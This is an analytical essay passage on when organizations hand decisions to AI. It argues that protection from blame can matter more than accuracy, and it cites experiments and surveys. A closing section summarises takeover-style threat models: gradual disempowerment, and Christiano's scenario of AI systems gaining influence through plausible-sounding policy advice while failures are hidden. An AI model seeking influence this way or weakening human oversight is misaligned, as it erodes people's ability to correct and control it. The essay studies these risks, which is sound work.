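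Common use by peers probably adds the most to a decision's defensibility and the least to its quality. According to eWeek's account of the research by Reif and colleagues, negative impressions of AI users declined when the manager judging them used AI too or when AI suited the task. As use spreads, the social penalty should shrink and an error that everyone's model makes will look like bad luck. Neither effect depends on the model being right. Wide use could improve quality indirectly if people report the errors they find, but a firm whose staff all use one model may also lose the disagreements that used to expose mistakes.

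Checking the sources and rerunning the comparison without the bidders' names would improve decisions more reliably than any of these, but the two checks do little to protect a manager from blame as long as directors are satisfied with a good memo. If directors asked for the results of both checks before signing, a manager who cared only about avoiding blame would have reason to do them.

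## How good AI must be before managers and officials hand decisions over

How good AI must be before people hand decisions to it depends heavily on how quickly and fully they can check its answers. A supermarket planner who asks an AI system how much soup to order can check the answer against sales within weeks. A chief executive who asks whether to buy a competitor may wait five years to learn how the purchase turned out, and will never see what would have happened without it.

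There are three serious answers to the question of how good AI must be before managers and officials hand decisions over to it. The first is that its judgment only has to be defensible, because the people they answer to can often judge only the process. The second is that a system has to be accurate before anyone can use it to deflect blame, because nobody accepts an excuse that rests on a source they don't respect. The third is that managers' motives hardly matter in the long run, because competition and elections remove organizations that decide badly.

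### When the audience cannot judge the result

It is often hard to tell from the results whether a decision was good. If profits fall after a merger, the cause may be the merger, a recession or a new competitor. A welfare reform may take years to change how many people find work, and by then the economy and perhaps the government will have changed too. Boards and voters can still ask whom the decision-maker consulted, which alternatives they compared and what reasons they gave. A language model can easily provide advice, comparisons and reasons, whether or not its judgment is sound. If decisions are judged this way, an executive can hand over the choice without risking much blame as soon as the board regards the model as a proper source of advice.

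American courts already judge government agencies in roughly this way. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that judges who lack the expertise to say whether an agency decided correctly can still check that it gave reasons and considered all the evidence in the record. Caputo proposes similar checks for AI systems that help govern AI. But the law also requires the agency's true reasons, not a plausible justification written afterwards. A director reading a model's memo cannot easily tell whether the reasons in it are the true ones.

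In one experiment, students were less likely to accept the answer of an AI assistant that had always been wrong, but only if they had learned the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, those who disagreed with the assistant on the fifth question switched to its answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. When they did not learn the right answers, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent.

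The students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet they followed both equally on the last question, where they had very little confidence in their own answers. In the first four conversations, which included questions they felt sure about, the wrong assistant persuaded them in 53 per cent of disagreements, compared with 83 per cent for the right one. An executive who has bought ten companies may likewise catch bad advice that a newcomer would miss.

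Jones and colleagues measured whether people believed the advice, not whether a superior would accept it as an excuse. Still, a board that cannot tell a good adviser from a bad one has little basis for rejecting the excuse. Jones and colleagues also point out that business outcomes depend on so many things that it may be unclear whether the AI caused a failure.

### Earning enough respect to take the blame

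According to the second answer, a system can protect managers from blame if it has a record of being right, but it loses that ability by failing publicly. Giving reasons is not enough, because an astrologer can do that too, and a manager who blamed a bad forecast on an astrologer would be in more trouble.

People can be very unforgiving of a machine's mistakes. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business-school students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some saw their own, and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

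The model predicted the real results much better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 against their 0.16. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, people who saw both the model's predictions and the human ones were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 per cent of them saw it do better. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but their confidence in themselves mostly stayed the same after they saw their own larger errors.

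In one of the studies, participants chose between the model and another person, which is closer to a director's position. They were also less likely to choose the model after seeing it err. If directors react the same way, a manager whose system makes a visible mistake loses protection from blame, even if the manager would have made more mistakes alone. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person.

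Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later found the opposite tendency, a preference for algorithmic over human judgment, in *Algorithm appreciation*. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that people sometimes follow identical advice more readily if it comes from an algorithm, but lose trust in algorithms faster after errors, and that experts are more averse to algorithms than other people are. These findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of a machine and then judge its errors harshly. The students in the feedback experiments behaved this way, relying heavily on the AI from the start and less only after evidence that it was wrong.

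A review of more than 160 studies, summarized by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a person and the task, such as predicting sales, does not call for personal treatment. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu explains that people are averse to AI if either condition fails. Many voters would probably say that a decision about someone's welfare claim calls for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. The 2015 findings are therefore an unreliable guide to how a director will react to an AI system's mistake in 2026.

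Letting people adjust an algorithm's output can also make them less reluctant to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. A manager who wants to avoid blame may not want this option, since changing the forecast would make the manager partly responsible for any error.

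The weakness of the second answer is that respect need not come from accuracy on the task in question, as buyers' trust in ratings of mortgage securities showed. A system with hardly any track record can also gain respect through a regulator's approval. And a failure destroys respect only if somebody notices it, which again depends on how quickly and clearly results arrive.

### Competition and elections as a filter

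If every retailer chose its ordering system to protect its managers from blame, those with bad systems would still have empty shelves or unsold stock, and would lose customers to the others. After some years, most of the surviving retailers would be using accurate systems, though no manager had set out to find one. Voters can similarly remove a government whose policies fail. This argument is strong because it holds even if nobody knows which system is best.

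Some economic models assume that a firm picks the cheaper option. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), an organization gives a task to an AI agent when the agent's risk-adjusted cost is lower than a person's. The risks include unreliability, rule-breaking and reputational damage, so the model can explain why a firm might refuse a cheap system. It leaves out how the firm divides accountability between humans and AI, and therefore the manager's private interest in avoiding blame. In the invoice example, that interest conflicts with the company's when a system errs on between 9 and 15 per cent of invoices, because the manager would accept the system and the company would not.

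Competition can take a long time to close such a gap. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The firms without algorithms may have had other strengths, but competition ought to work well in forecasting, and it had not yet forced them to change. Competition works even less well when every firm makes the same mistake. A bank that used the Gaussian copula did not fall behind its competitors, because they used it too.

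Markets and elections also judge an organization as a whole. A retailer with excellent inventory forecasts can survive terrible advice on mergers. Voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, and no Australian minister lost office over Robodebt while it was running. Their filtering effect should therefore be strongest for decisions that an organization makes often and that soon cost it money if they are wrong.

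### Demand forecasts and mergers

Under the handover rule, a manager who cares only about blame will accept a system with a higher error rate than their own if the audience blames them less for following it. Two examples with invented figures show what the rule leaves out. A planner forecasts demand for 500 products a week and gets 20 per cent badly wrong. A chief executive approves or rejects one merger a year and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The table gives the highest error rate each would accept in a system, first with the invoice example's reduction in blame and then with the smaller reduction that Leib and colleagues measured. It also gives the time an auditor would need for an 80 per cent chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that the system was worse than the person.

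| | Demand forecasts | Mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own error rate | 20% | 30% |
| Worst system accepted (invoice example) | 33% | 50% |
| Time needed to show that it is worse | Under a week | About 90 years |
| Worst system accepted (Leib and colleagues) | 25% | 37.5% |
| Time needed to show that it is worse | Just over two weeks | About 620 years |

The chief executive would accept an AI system that did no better on mergers than a coin toss if it gave as much protection from blame as the system in the invoice example. Unlike a coin toss, the system offers protection because it comes with a long analysis of the target company's customers, debts and patents.

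The system would not protect the planner from blame for long. Forecasts for different products tend to go wrong together, so the auditor might need a month or two instead of a week, but the sales director would soon know that the system was worse than the planner. After that, relying on it would look careless. If the planner's penalty for an error is now 130 units when following the system and 100 when working alone, the planner will accept only a system that errs on 15 per cent of forecasts or fewer, which means it must be better than the person it replaces. Algorithm aversion could raise the standard further, since participants in the 2015 experiments often rejected a model that they had seen outperform them.

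The board has no comparable moment of discovery. It could learn faster by pooling its records with those of other companies, as researchers did with investment consultants' recommendations. But companies would have to publish what their systems had advised, including advice against mergers that never happened, and somebody would have to decide which mergers had been mistakes. Until then, the system only has to satisfy a reasonably well-informed board. Experienced directors will reject an analysis that misunderstands the business, but they are judging the quality of the argument, and today's language models can write a good argument for either side.

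A welfare policy resembles the merger, though some of the individual decisions made under it do not. Many people who received a Robodebt demand could see at once from their payslips that it was wrong, yet the scheme continued for years. Unless quick feedback reaches someone whose opinion the decision-maker fears, it doesn't raise the quality a system needs.

An organization could state explicitly how good the AI must be. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that a company blend the AI's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated. The AI's weight, between 0 and 1, would depend mainly on evidence from outside the system and on the risks involved, rather than on the AI's stated confidence. Under this rule, a company could soon give the AI most of the weight in decisions about soup, but it would have little evidence to justify doing so for mergers.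 Managers who wanted only protection from blame might rely on the AI more for mergers than for soup, because a bad system is least likely to get them blamed where nobody can check it.

### How far organizations had gone by late 2026

In surveys from 2026, many organizations reported letting AI act without approval, though the share varied widely between surveys. The consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 41 per cent said their organizations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6 per cent said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over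 half said their AI could act on its own and 87 per cent wanted better controls.

Other companies are much more cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that all the wholesale firms, 90 per cent of the retailers and 85 per cent of the construction firms in its survey let AI agents look up information but not take action. Part of the disagreement must come from the questions asked. An agent that reorders printer paper can "act on its own", but respondents may disagree about whether its choices are material.

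Failures have evidently not stopped these systems from spreading. In the Chinese version of EY's press release, 99 per cent of organizations reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year that required somebody to step in. If any visible error destroyed respect for a system, we would expect far fewer than 41 per cent to be letting agents decide. But the category is broad enough to include trivial incidents, and EY sells advice on controlling these systems, so it has an interest in showing that controls are needed.

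One finding does fit the view that handover depends on accuracy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75 per cent of companies using autonomous agents let them make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. Software failures tend to show up quickly, so companies may have seen some and pulled back. The 19-point fall in a month could also reflect a different mix of respondents.

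These figures don't show why anyone handed a decision over. The surveys also provide little information about decisions on mergers or public policy, where defensibility would matter most.

### When fear of blame keeps a better system out

People can hand over decisions too late as well as too early. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than people. Most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Where a system is already better, each month of delay means more wrongly jailed defendants or more empty shelves. A manager who delays because the director regards using AI as shirking is making a defensive decision.

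Managers who lose respect by relying on AI may reject a system even when it is more accurate than people. Cover from blame can correct this. If it just makes up for the lost respect, managers will accept the system exactly when it is more accurate, as the company would want. The right amount of cover therefore depends on how strongly managers resist using AI. As using AI becomes normal and the resistance fades, the same cover will start to make managers accept systems that are worse than people.

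EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of 1,667 senior executives had seen governance, risk or compliance hold up action driven by AI. Some of these delays presumably protected officials rather than customers, while others will have stopped a system that did not work, but the share of each cannot be determined from the survey.

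### Choices with no right answer

Accuracy is the wrong test for some decisions. A doctor who can save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old, but not both, will wrong somebody either way. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher (2022) calls these choices tragic, meaning that they force a person to sacrifice one moral obligation to another. People can pretend that there was no conflict, accept responsibility and live with it, or pass the choice to somebody else. All three responses have drawbacks. Passing the choice on can just move the distress to other people, as social media companies do when they pay moderators to look at horrifying material so that users don't have to.

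A machine can make the choice without suffering. Danaher argues that sparing people this suffering is worthwhile, but only if they accept that nobody may be to blame afterwards. He therefore defends what Davies criticizes as an accountability sink, though only for a limited class of decisions. He also requires that people be confident that the system is reliable and takes the competing moral claims into account, and that they not hand over so many choices that they lose the ability to make them.

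The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a system divide the budget between treatments remain as responsible as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose to use the system. Danaher replies that when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field, their choice to use an arbitrator can be blameless whatever the arbitrator decides. They asked so that someone else would make the decision.

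The argument is also easy to abuse. Other philosophers use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's responsibility by passing a decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when they helped advertisers target antisemites. Danaher acknowledges the danger and wants organizations to debate openly whether a choice really is tragic before they hand it over. He also suggests insurance funds to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

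A manager who wants protection from blame has an incentive to call a hard choice tragic. A merger is hard because the facts are uncertain, and better judgment would help. Whether someone owed a Robodebt debt was a question of fact. Danaher's argument covers neither case, but it does cover some of the decisions officials dread most, such as which patients get a scarce drug. For those decisions, an AI system could be good enough if it just weighs the claims as carefully as a person would.

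### Why early handover matters for human control

Some researchers worry that people could gradually lose control over their societies as AI makes more and more decisions, without any sudden takeover by a hostile system. The two best-known accounts of this danger give reasons other than blame for the handover.

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), argues that machine learning, because it improves by trial and error, will be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that are hard to measure, such as making people safer. In this scenario, human reasoning gradually becomes unable to compete. Corporations pursue profit by increasingly harmful means, officials hide failures behind good figures, and people may never agree that things have gone wrong. A country that held back would fall behind economically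 and militarily. The essay also describes AI systems that seek influence by making "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations" so that more people will consult them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. They expect companies to hand over authority because AI will eventually make better and faster decisions, can be copied cheaply, and faces less regulation than human workers. They expect governments to want military and economic strength, efficient administration and officials who don't disobey. They do not list protection from blame among these incentives.

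Adding blame to these accounts is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one. A director's approval of a memo is easy to measure, while the value of the decision is not, so a system trained on approval would pursue the kind of goal that worries Christiano. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI takes over a job once it is more competitive than people, and the inference would mainly change the timing. If defensibility is enough, people could hand over strategy and policy while AI judgment is still worse than theirs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A handover driven by defensibility depends less on that assumption, since systems that write acceptable reasons already exist.

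Early handover matters more because people cannot easily reverse it. In the invoice example, a manager who errs on 9 per cent of invoices will adopt a system that errs on up to 15 per cent. Suppose that a manager who later switches the system off and then makes an error gets 150 units of blame, as for an override. Deciding alone would then bring an average of 13.5 units of blame per invoice, so the manager keeps the system until its error rate passes 22.5 per cent. The manager would therefore keep a system that errs on 20 per cent of invoices, even though they would not have adopted it at that rate. With the penalties that Leib and colleagues measured, the two limits are about 11 and 13 per cent, so the gap remains but is much smaller.

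Lost skill would raise the error rate at which switching the system off becomes worthwhile. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI is about to replace, sometimes before the AI can do the job. If a manager's own error rate doubles from lack of practice, the system's error rate must also be twice as high before switching it off is worthwhile. By then, keeping the system may even be the better decision.

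An organization can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance when it will take decisions back. If people keep deciding a random tenth of invoices, they stay in practice, the company can compare their errors with the system's, and a manager who switches the system off can cite the comparison. This works for invoices and loans, but a company that makes one merger a year would have to write down the reasons for its own choice before consulting the system, and keep both those reasons and the system's answer.
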